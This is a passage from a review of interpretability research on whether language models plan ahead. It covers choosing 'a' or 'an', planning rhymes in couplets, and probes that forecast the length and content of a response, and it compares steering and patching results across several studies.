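Kim and Lee then made 500 artificial tokens by drawing random vectors that statistically resemble those of real words. They set how vowel-like each token was by moving it along the direction they had found. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the token, continuing from "I saw". Moving the token from the consonant end to the vowel end shifted all three models from "a" to "an". No training text contained these tokens, so a stored phrase can't explain the choice. However, the token was already in the prompt, so the model only had to look up a word it was about to copy, while in the accountant task it also has to come up with the word.

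### Does the model forecast the noun?

Kim and Lee looked for that missing step in Wikipedia text. They trained a linear map to take the hidden state where the model is about to choose an article and predict the final hidden state one token later, where it chooses the noun. In the late layers, the five most likely tokens according to the map included the word that actually followed the article about 90% of the time at best, well above the rate at randomly chosen positions. They kept only passages where the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the word after it, so the 90% applies to unusually predictable text.

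They also used the map to carry the vowel direction back to the position where the model chooses the article, then set the hidden state's component along the resulting direction to its average for the other article. At the best layers, this flipped 84–90% of choices. The same experiment flipped 86% in Llama-3.3-70B, 75% for French "le/la" against "l'", and 66% for Italian "un" against "uno".

These effects are large, but they may not come from a forecast of the noun. In late layers, the hidden state also contains the choice of article, and "an" is a strong clue that the next word starts with a vowel sound. The direction that predicts the noun's first sound could therefore be largely the direction for "an". Moving along it would then flip the article without changing any representation of the noun. The steering worked only in late layers, as we would expect if this explanation were right.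 Hanna and Ameisen avoid part of this problem because they select features for the noun, and because blocking indirect effects removes most of those features' influence on the article.

The models don't reliably use the same information to pick the article and to answer questions about sound. When Kim and Lee asked them whether an artificial word began with a vowel or a consonant sound, moving the word along the same direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. Asking a model about a word's sound is therefore a poor way to find out what it uses to pick the article when it writes.

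### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested more models with a simpler method. They wrote questions for 20 nouns, half of which start with a vowel, and paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". For each pair, they computed a difference-of-means steering vector from 13 suggestive questions per noun and added it at a single position near the end of a new question.

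In all 23 models, which had 1 to 32 billion weights, steering made the target noun more common and shifted the article to match. On questions that already suggested the other noun, steering raised the target to only a fraction of its normal frequency. It worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer. The suspected reason is that the model spreads its answer over several positions and layers, so one edit changes only part of it.

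A difference between "heart" questions and "eye" questions might contain a preference for "a" as well as for "heart", in which case both words would change without one depending on the other. A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B addresses this worry with prompts like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by an answer starting "Now there". The correct number was always 1 or 3.

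Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to 1 in 9.0%. Results varied a lot between questions, and on the one about keys the figures were 93% and 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered 1. So the new verb alone didn't produce the new number, and the vector must have carried something about the answer itself, which supports planning. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. That vector seems to carry grammar and no planned answer, which is a reason to doubt planning in this direction.

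### Where planning is patchy

Models' success with English articles carries over only partly to similar choices in other languages, which is evidence against one general planning ability. In Spanish, a model has to choose "el" or "la" to match a noun's gender, as in "el pulpo" for the octopus. Hanna and Ameisen found that no Qwen3 model exceeded a recall of 0.6 for "la", and that editing planning features had little effect. They found few such features, and those responded to the English word, which has no gender.

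Chinese, which Qwen models handle well, gave better results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a bit like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the noun determines which one. In a small test of ten sentences, replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the expected measure word 20% of the time in the weakest model and 52% in the best. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, when planning lowers their training loss enough.

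Nainani and colleagues found a similar mixture in code. They took 60 simple Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which is trained further to follow requests, solves. Their procedure labelled 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One problem asks for a list of pairs sorted by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma after the list's name, a feature for the later "1" was already active. Subtracting that feature made the model close the bracket instead. This left out the instruction on how to sort, and the program failed its test.

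Some of their other labels are harder to accept. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, they trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the first layer at token 18, on the word "find", about 160 tokens before the formula begins. The model has read very little by then, and that layer has done almost no computation. The feature may just have several unrelated meanings, a problem they list as a limitation of their method.

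Nainani and colleagues also ran the base model, which hasn't had instruction tuning, on the 24 labelled problems. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and subtracting the minus-sign feature gave the right answer. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. The base model's six failures on planning problems are weak evidence of refinement, because they had picked only problems the tuned model solves, and the planning problems may be harder.

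Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models makes it clearer that base models can plan, and that tuning doesn't always help. At 1.7B parameters and above, the base versions of Qwen3 had higher recall for "an" than the tuned versions. The tuned versions were far better at choosing between "is" and "are", even though the base models could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to practice, since the article task resembles ordinary pretraining text, while instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics.

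## Planning a rhyme: what the experiments found and where they disagree

A model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant" plans only one word ahead. A rhyming couplet requires more planning, because the rhyme may come eight tokens after the line break and the words before it also have to make sense. The best-known evidence that a model can plan this far ahead comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

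When researchers traced "rabbit" back through the model's features, they found important parts of the computation at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features on the word "it" in "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then promoted the output "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without a planned ending and then picking a last word that rhymed with "grab it" and suited a hungry creature.

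### Rabbit, habit and green

The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. To test their effect, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They made this edit at one position at a time, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

The words in between changed as well. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". If the edit had changed only the ending, the line would have been "His hunger was like a starving habit", which makes little sense. In a second graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons.

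For a broader test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. This figure covers only the last word, and the published lines vary in how naturally they lead up to it. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" edit produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "green" fits the meadow. But after "There once was a bot named Claude", it produced "who tried to be helpful and green". One "rabbit" edit produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. Some of the 70% may reflect a change of subject more than a plan to end on a certain word.

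The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the researchers published no steering strengths, and that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result end to end, because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Other researchers have had to look for the same behaviour in open models.

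### Looking the rhyme up at the last moment

A model can also rhyme without planning. Hanna and Ameisen worked out in some detail how Qwen3 models do it. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, then had each model complete them by always choosing its most likely token. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

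They then traced the rhyme word in up to 100 successful couplets per model, including "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models begin the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through the second line of this couplet, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active. These direct attention back to features that mark the end of the first line. Attention heads then copy the features for the "-ayed" sound forward, and those raise the scores of words such as "laid".

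Editing these features had the expected effects. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the near-the-end features by five early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Setting the same features to minus five times their normal value cut the larger models' rhyme rate from 100% (the test used only couplets that had rhymed) to below 20%. Doing this to the features that mark the end of the first line reduced rhyming about as much.

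This lookup mechanism makes many planning experiments hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher changes the hidden state at "fright" so that it carries the sound of "day", and the next line then ends in "away". The model may have planned "away" from the start, or it may have written most of the line without a planned ending and retrieved the altered sound only near the end. The last word is the same in both cases, so the evidence has to come from the words before it. If the model planned, those words should change to lead up to the new rhyme.

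Moving the edit to the line break helps establish where the model stores the information, but the ambiguity remains because the model could also attend to that position from later ones.

### From the rhyme word to the line break

Ma and Rui studied that question in 14 models from three families. They used probes to predict the rhyme from the line break and from the first token of the new line, and measured how much more accurate the probes were at the line break. In Gemma-3 this difference grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B, but clear in the largest models.

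Patching the line break changed the rhyme substantially only in Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui replaced the line break's hidden state at layer 33, 63% of second lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the rhyme word worked well in this model's early layers but lost its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. They call this a handoff of the information that matters for the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break.

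They also patched all layers at a position at once. At the line break, this redirected 67% of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in any other model. In Llama-3.1-70B it redirected 2%, although the same edit at the rhyme word redirected 75%.

Five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, account for most of the handoff. To test them, Ma and Rui proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced, and saved what each head then wrote at the line break.
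2. They ran the prompt again with nothing replaced except the output of the selected heads at the line break, for which they used the saved values.

Replacing only the five heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Replacing random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing the feed-forward blocks in a simpler version of the test.

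All these patching results come from five pairs of prompts, such as one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", with 20 samples per pair. At layer 33 the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the 63% is a rough figure. The evidence for the handoff is stronger, because Ma and Rui also steered at the line break with ten rhyme sounds and held-out prompts. When they steered between layers 30 and 40, 85–95% of lines in Gemma-3-27B took the target rhyme.

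Maar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma-3-27B responds to steering at the line break. Of their 23 models, the only others with a pronounced effect there were the versions of Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. An autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme. It is inactive after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond specifically to the line break, which fits the failure of steering at the line break in that model.

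The handoff is only partial. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to either the rhyme word or the line break alone, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both, so either position is apparently enough for the model to rhyme. When Ma and Rui's patching gave the two positions conflicting rhymes, the model followed the line break more often than not.

Jacopin looked for a plan at the line break in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and found none. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break. The model began the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples but did not switch to rhyming with it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

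That failure could mean that Jacopin had picked the wrong features, so a second test didn't use features. It used pairs of poems identical up to the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the model's whole state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from the other poem. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. The two states did differ, so the line break held some trace of the rhyme word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

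These results agree with Ma and Rui's, since most of their models also didn't use the information stored at the line break. The results don't rule out planning in small models, which could plan from the rhyme word instead. Studies disagree about whether Gemma 2 2B plans. Nainani and colleagues tested it on the poem task from the Claude study and, by their own criteria, classed its behavior as improvisation. Maar and colleagues report evidence of planning in all 23 models they tested, including Gemma 2 2B.

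### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues designed the clearest test. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. They computed steering vectors from 85 of each sound's lines and kept the other 20 for testing. Then they steered between 20 pairs of sounds by changing the state at a single token, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line. For each model and pair, they used the layer and position that worked best.

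Steered lines ended in the target rhyme about as often as the same model normally rhymed, except in a few models that rhymed poorly to begin with. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model. A model that looked up the altered sound at the last moment, without planning the rhyme, could also have produced these results.

They then took the second lines the models had written and had the models regenerate the last word. For example, Gemma 2 9B had completed a couplet about a brick house with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted "trick" and the first line, so the model's input was only "And stood for years, enduring every", which gave no sign that a rhyme was due and no word to rhyme with. If the model had written those words without planning the ending, it should have no special tendency to finish the line with an "-ick" word.

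All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme sounds came up. With steered lines, the models produced the new rhyme almost as often as they had produced the original one from unsteered lines. Steering at the line break gave similar results in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. This passes the test because the edit changed the earlier words, and those words made the new rhyme more likely.

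One weakness is that deleting the first line doesn't remove its subject. A first line ending in "night" is often about an evening, and a second line about an evening might well end in "night" without any planning. A steering vector averaged over many such lines could carry the same association. Maar and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing sets of example lines in which one rhyme word was too common, but ten lines about evenings can end in ten different words, so the subject could still influence how the second line ends.

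It is also unclear how far ahead the preparation begins. When the researchers steered Gemma-3-27B towards "-ight", its top choice after the opening word "Now" changed from "it" to "all", but its overall probabilities barely changed there. They changed substantially only at a comma later in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads read the rhyme from the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the next token only near the end of the second line. In the brick-house couplet, steering towards "-ain" changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain" but left the words before it, "And stood for years, enduring", unchanged. In four such examples, giving only those two heads the outputs they had under steering reproduced 59–93% of the steering's effect on the preferred ending.

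Hanna and Ameisen's results on rhyme planning in Qwen3 were more negative. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strongly amplified those from another couplet. About 40% of the 14B model's lines switched to the new rhyme, or up to 60% if lines that matched only the vowel were counted. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, and in the 8B and 14B models, the edited line diverged from the original sooner than it would have through random sampling alone.

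But the new words didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the edited one, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with either line, though it should have done so more often with the edited line if the new words led up to it. When they stopped steering, the model still finished the edited line with the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. It finished the original line that way nearly every time, but this comparison is biased because they had kept only couplets in which the original line had already led to a rhyme.

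Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of planning over a shorter distance. In a few couplets that ended in a phrase like "in the night", a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the words leading up to it. To see what such features do, they amplified them while the models continued simple children's stories. Sometimes the model wrote a phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to fit it.

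### Size, site and metric

The studies differ most on the last question in this table:

| Study | Models | Did the edit change the rhyme? | Did the words in between lead up to the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the line break | Yes, in a few published examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Yes, at the rhyme word; at the line break mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B | Yes, more often than chance |
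| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | About 40% of the time in the larger models | Little sign of it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Yes, at the rhyme word in most; at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | No, at the line break | No; steering mostly changed how the line began |

Maar and colleagues tested Qwen3, as did Hanna and Ameisen, so the choice of models can't explain their whole disagreement. Much of it probably comes from the metric. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could look back and find the new rhyme whichever words came just before the rhyming word. For example, the unfinished line "Soaring above bathed in a golden" would naturally end in "light". But if a model can look back and find "-ing", it may well write "ring", and the preparation for "light" would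 hardly show in the score. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the rhyme had to come from the unfinished line alone.

Their test is therefore more sensitive, but it is also easier to pass, because a slight average tendency is enough to beat chance even if it comes entirely from the last two or three words. The two findings are compatible if Qwen3 models prepare a little late in the line but find the rhyme mostly by lookup. That would also fit the "in the night" features.

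Differences in how the teams edited the hidden state may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen's edit left out the rhyme features their search had missed, so part of the old rhyme probably survived and competed with the new one. A difference-of-means vector is more powerful but less specific, since it can include subject matter. The strength of the edit also varies between models. Jacopin found that vectors built this way had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, and Maar and colleagues' method would multiply both by 1.5. The raw lengths exaggerate the variation because hidden states also differ in size between models, but small differences between models in steering success still don't mean much.

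A steering experiment can appear to succeed because the model repeats the injected word. When Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B, the number of lines ending in the target sound rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But a line that begins with "around" and repeats it at the end counts towards that total. When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, the count was 17 without the injection and zero with it. This recount wasn't in the registered plan, but it reverses the result. Other studies that inject a word and then count it would benefit from the same check.

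The site of the edit explains an apparent conflict between the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open models. Lindsey and colleagues found that edits to Claude worked only at the line break, while Maar and colleagues found that steering at the rhyme word worked in every model they tested. But the Claude experiment edited features for whole words, such as "rabbit", which are active only at the line break. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, the sound that activates these features comes from the rhyme word, "it". Editing the sound there might have worked in Claude as well.

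Finding a single effective position isn't evidence of planning on its own. Jacopin also found one when the prompt ended just before the rhyme word, but it was the last token, where any vector that promotes a word most directly influences the output. Random features also had their largest effects there, though these were far smaller. The Claude result is stronger evidence because the effective position came a whole line before the word it changed.

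Larger models rhyme more often, and the edits by Hanna and Ameisen worked better in them, but size doesn't determine where a model stores the rhyme. The line break has a strong effect in Gemma 2 9B and none in Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui leave open why Gemma-3-27B differs. No one has run the regeneration test on a model larger than 32B, so it is unknown whether Llama-3.1-70B, which relies on the rhyme word, prepares for its rhymes any better than the smaller models do.

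Model size may matter more for planning a particular word than for planning a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a plan for the sound alone wouldn't determine which one the model writes. Steering at the line break changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than steering between sounds had. These two models seem to plan the sound more strongly than the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for the individual words "rabbit" and "habit", and no open model has yet matched its results with individual words.

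## Planning a whole answer, and how far ahead models look

A rhyming couplet calls for a plan about eight tokens ahead, but a chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of tokens. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked whether a model already holds facts about its whole answer when it has read the prompt and written nothing. They trained probes on hidden states to predict six properties of the answer:

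| Property | Task for the model | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow an instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps, up to eight |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals appears |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which of five options the model picks |
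| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then take a stance | Whether the stance matches the facts |

"Answer confidence" is a slightly misleading name, because the label records whether the model is right and not how sure it is.

The researchers wanted properties that the first token wouldn't reveal. If a prompt asks for a yes or no in either French or English, a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language, even if the model had planned nothing. In the tasks that end in a choice, the researchers therefore prompted the model to explain its choice before stating it.

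They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and had every model always pick its most likely token. For the two numerical properties they reported rank correlations, which are 1 if the probe puts the answers in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. In the tuned models, these were 0.80–0.85 for length and 0.67–0.82 for reasoning steps. On prompts from a different dataset, they fell to 0.47–0.64 for length and 0.47–0.66 for reasoning steps. For the other four properties, the probes clearly beat random guessing.

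The probes did better on larger models within each of four model families, at sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, though this comparison covered only length and character choice. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own answer's length or name the animal in advance, even the tuned models did far worse than the probes.

Accuracy also changed as the answer went on. For the animal and for correctness, it was high at the first token, dipped in the middle and recovered near the end. The researchers suggest that a model starts with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. The dip may instead come from the training data. According to the appendix, the researchers added training examples from answers cut off several tokens before the revealing word. A probe trained on states from the start and from late in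 the answer might well do worse in the middle. The test data apparently contain the same mixture, so the headline scores may not reflect the prompt's hidden states alone.

### Replacing the state that the probe reads

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment using only the last token of each prompt. They took 1,000 children's stories, gave the model the first sentence of each and asked for one more sentence with a new animal in it. The probes again did well on Llama 3 8B, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.6–0.7 at nearly every layer. The probes scored close to 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

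To test whether the models used the information the probes had found, the researchers replaced the states at the last position of each prompt, at every layer, with those from a random prompt that had led to a different animal. This guarantees that the answer begins with the same token as the second prompt's answer, and the model can use the copied states when generating every later token. If those states settled the choice of animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It did so in under 10% of cases in every model, and over 70% of the time the original animal didn't change. Llama 3 8B, the one model in both studies, was affected more than the others but stayed within these limits.

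The sentences showed little sign of planning either. In one story, a father and daughter are polishing a car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. The words before "fox" would fit a squirrel just as well, so the model did not need to choose the animal before it reached the noun.

This is a strong objection to treating the probe's success as evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that the model has no plan. The rest of the prompt kept its original hidden states, and later tokens could read those too. In the rhyming case, patching the line break did almost nothing in Llama-3.1-70B, while patching the rhyme word worked well. A plan for the animal could likewise be stored at earlier positions in the story. The experiment also covers only one of the six properties, and Dong and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

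### What the prompt gives away

When a model always picks its most likely token, the prompt fully determines the answer. Every property of the answer is then also a property of the prompt, and the only question is how hard it is to work out. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" invites several paragraphs, as anyone can see without access to a model. The hidden state at the end of the prompt certainly contains information about the question. A probe could learn that broad questions get long answers even if the model never prepares a length. (The forecast would still be useful to a company deciding which requests to run first.)

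Beating random guesses can't rule this out. A better baseline is a classifier that uses only the prompt's text, so that the comparison measures only what the hidden state adds. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made this comparison on 784 factual questions, using the strongest of four text baselines. The baselines ranged from a simple word-count classifier to one that was also given the question's subject and expected difficulty.

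"Answer confidence" measures whether the model will answer correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved this prediction by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the variation between test sets. So on these questions, nearly all the information the probe used to predict correctness was available from the question. The hidden state helped more in telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, with gains of 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B.

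In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This might explain the difference, though nobody has tested it. The prompt may account for a probe's success in one model and not in another, so each model needs its own baseline.

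Even a probe that outperforms a text classifier may do no better than a simpler signal. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a probe that predicts how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics problems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.11 higher than a word-count classifier. But it scored only 0.033 higher than a predictor based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. With 135 groups of problems, that smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

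Kazei also pushed the hidden state along a "refusal" direction just before the first token, which could make all of Qwen3-1.7B's answers open like refusals. Only about a third of them went on to refuse, and the rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, while leaving its hidden state alone, produced refusals at the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control how the answer opens, with the opening words leading to any refusal that follows. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the openings became full refusals when the push was larger than the hidden state, compared with 30–40% for gentler pushes.

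### How far ahead the next words are readable

In Ma and Rui's control on ordinary text, probes on hidden states became steadily less accurate at predicting tokens further ahead. At eight tokens, they did no better than guessing from token frequencies. This held at every layer of all three models, even though a probe counted as right if the true token was among its top five guesses. In couplets, the probes did far better over a similar distance.

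This control shows that couplets are special, but models may still look eight or more tokens ahead in other writing. The control concerns exact tokens, and the eighth token from now may well be "the" or a comma. Models could plan less specific things further ahead, and other researchers have reported decoding the subject of the next paragraph.

Written reasoning is a natural place to look for longer plans, because each step is supposed to lead to an answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probe on 12 tasks to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer from a hidden state. The probe adjusts the hidden state with a small trained network. To predict tokens and answers, it then passes the result through the model's own output matrix. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, which they had trained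 on the tasks in the hope of seeing planning at its best.

In the Parity task, models determine whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list, working through it digit by digit. In the specially trained model, the probe's score for the final answer was 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, where guessing gives 0.50, and 0.97 after the last. The figures for Qwen3-32B were almost the same. Because the last digit was already in the prompt, a model that looked one digit ahead could have computed the answer a step earlier.

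Parity is an extreme case, though, because transformers are notoriously bad at it without intermediate steps. The models scored close to chance when they had to answer at once, so it would be surprising if their hidden states contained the answer before they had done the counting. Dong and colleagues also used CommonsenseQA, whose questions depend more on knowledge, and there the probe detected signs of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning.

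Xu and colleagues call these early signs a "gist" and argue that they don't come from a worked-out plan. On almost every task, the early probe was less accurate than the same model answering directly without reasoning. That fits their view, but a weak probe would also produce this result. The early signs were still useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident at the start, average accuracy across tasks fell by only 0.03 points. The model skipped its reasoning on 16% of CommonsenseQA questions and never on Parity.

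The specially trained model's top-five accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined on most tasks. It declined less on Parity and Cycle, where the task is to determine whether two points in a network are connected, because the reasoning in both tasks follows a fixed pattern.

At the start of the reasoning, the probe mostly couldn't predict its total length. Parity was an exception, but there the length grows with the number of digits in the prompt. On Cycle, the length depends on the path between the two points, which isn't visible at a glance, and the probe did poorly. This again suggests that a probe may be picking up features of the prompt rather than a plan, which is a reason to be careful with the high correlations for length and reasoning steps in Dong and colleagues' study.

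### Measuring shared information

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ask how much a model's computation on the prompt has in common with its later hidden states, rather than training a probe for each property. Hidden states are too long and detailed to compare directly, so the researchers first train a compressor that assigns each set of states one code from a fixed list. One code summarises the computation on the whole prompt, across all layers but the last, and another summarises the final-layer state from which the model picks a later token.

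They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of texts with prompt code a and later code b, p(a) is the share with prompt code a, and p(b) is the share with later code b. If the two codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

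Suppose there are only two codes of each kind, and 100 texts divide like this:

| | Later code X | Later code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt code A | 40 | 10 |
| Prompt code B | 10 | 40 |

Each code occurs in half the texts, so if the codes were unrelated, each cell would hold 25 texts. The mutual information is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. Someone who knew the prompt code could guess the later code correctly 80% of the time. If the counts for a token further ahead were 32, 18, 18 and 32, the guess would be right 64% of the time and the mutual information would be 0.06 bits, a fifth as much.

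Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied small models trained on an artificial grammar. They found that the prompt's computation shared most with the state that produced the next token, and about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later.

Models of the same design gave a very different curve on a path-finding task. The prompt lists the connections of a small random network in shuffled order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2, such as "1 11 8 2". The mutual information stayed high along the path, and on short paths it was even higher for the second point after the start than for the first.

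The tasks differ in how much the prompt determines. In the grammar task, a half-finished sentence can continue in many ways, and each token the model writes narrows down what can follow, so the state ten tokens later depends largely on tokens the model hasn't written yet. In the network task, the connections fix the correct paths before the model writes anything, and a first step is only right if the later steps reach the goal. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

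The prompt objection still applies to their measure. When the model picks the third point on a path, it can still read the list of connections through attention. Its state at that moment would therefore share information with the computation on the prompt even if it had worked out each point only when it got there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that they use mutual information only for comparisons within one experiment, not as a direct measure of planning. The codes also discard detail, so the absolute values mean little.

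A further test gives stronger evidence against the objection. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy, none of which overlapped. After the model wrote one correct path, the researchers measured how much information its computation on the prompt shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio of the first amount to the second was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. If the model had only stored the list of connections, its computation shouldn't have shared more information with the other correct path than with the decoy, so it seems to have computed something about which paths reach the goal.

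Sion's experiment on rejected moves, by contrast, found almost no trace of how the rejected branch continued. It used a general-purpose model on an unfamiliar puzzle, while these small models had trained only on path-finding. Neither study shows that a model uses information about the rejected branch when it chooses.

### When the early plan changes

All these measurements compare an early hidden state with what the model eventually writes. If a model planned far ahead and then changed its plan, its early states would predict the later text badly, and it might seem to plan only a short way ahead. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that something like this happens. On their account, text written by people differs subtly from text a model would write, so a human prompt leaves the model uncertain how to continue.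 It first relies on general habits. As its own text accumulates, it becomes less uncertain, and its plan shifts towards what the prompt calls for and then settles.

They tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B write 60 guesses of the heights of random British adults, with 69 different starting values. They then fitted a regression to predict each guess from the hidden state at the comma three places earlier. The regression explained more of the variance later in the sequence, reaching nearly 80% in Llama and close to 100% in Qwen.

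Repetition could explain much of this. The models always picked their most likely token, which tends to make them fall into loops, and a loop is easy to predict without any plan. The prompt asked for independent guesses, but the models may not have produced them. Each regression also had only 69 examples and around 4,000 inputs, so a good fit isn't very informative unless it holds for new sequences.

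In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. The first number they produced was often too low. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved towards 10. When Yan and colleagues prompted Llama with 64 numbers it had generated itself, its first new number averaged 9.4.

This supports their account, but the pattern isn't consistent. With a true mean of −10, Llama's first number was about −14 in both conditions, and with a mean of −30 it was further off when it followed the model's own numbers. In Qwen, none of the seven differences between the conditions was statistically significant. The experiment also measures only the numbers the models wrote, so it shows that first steps can be biased, but not that the model had a plan and dropped it. Showing that would require evidence from hidden states.

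### What sets the horizon

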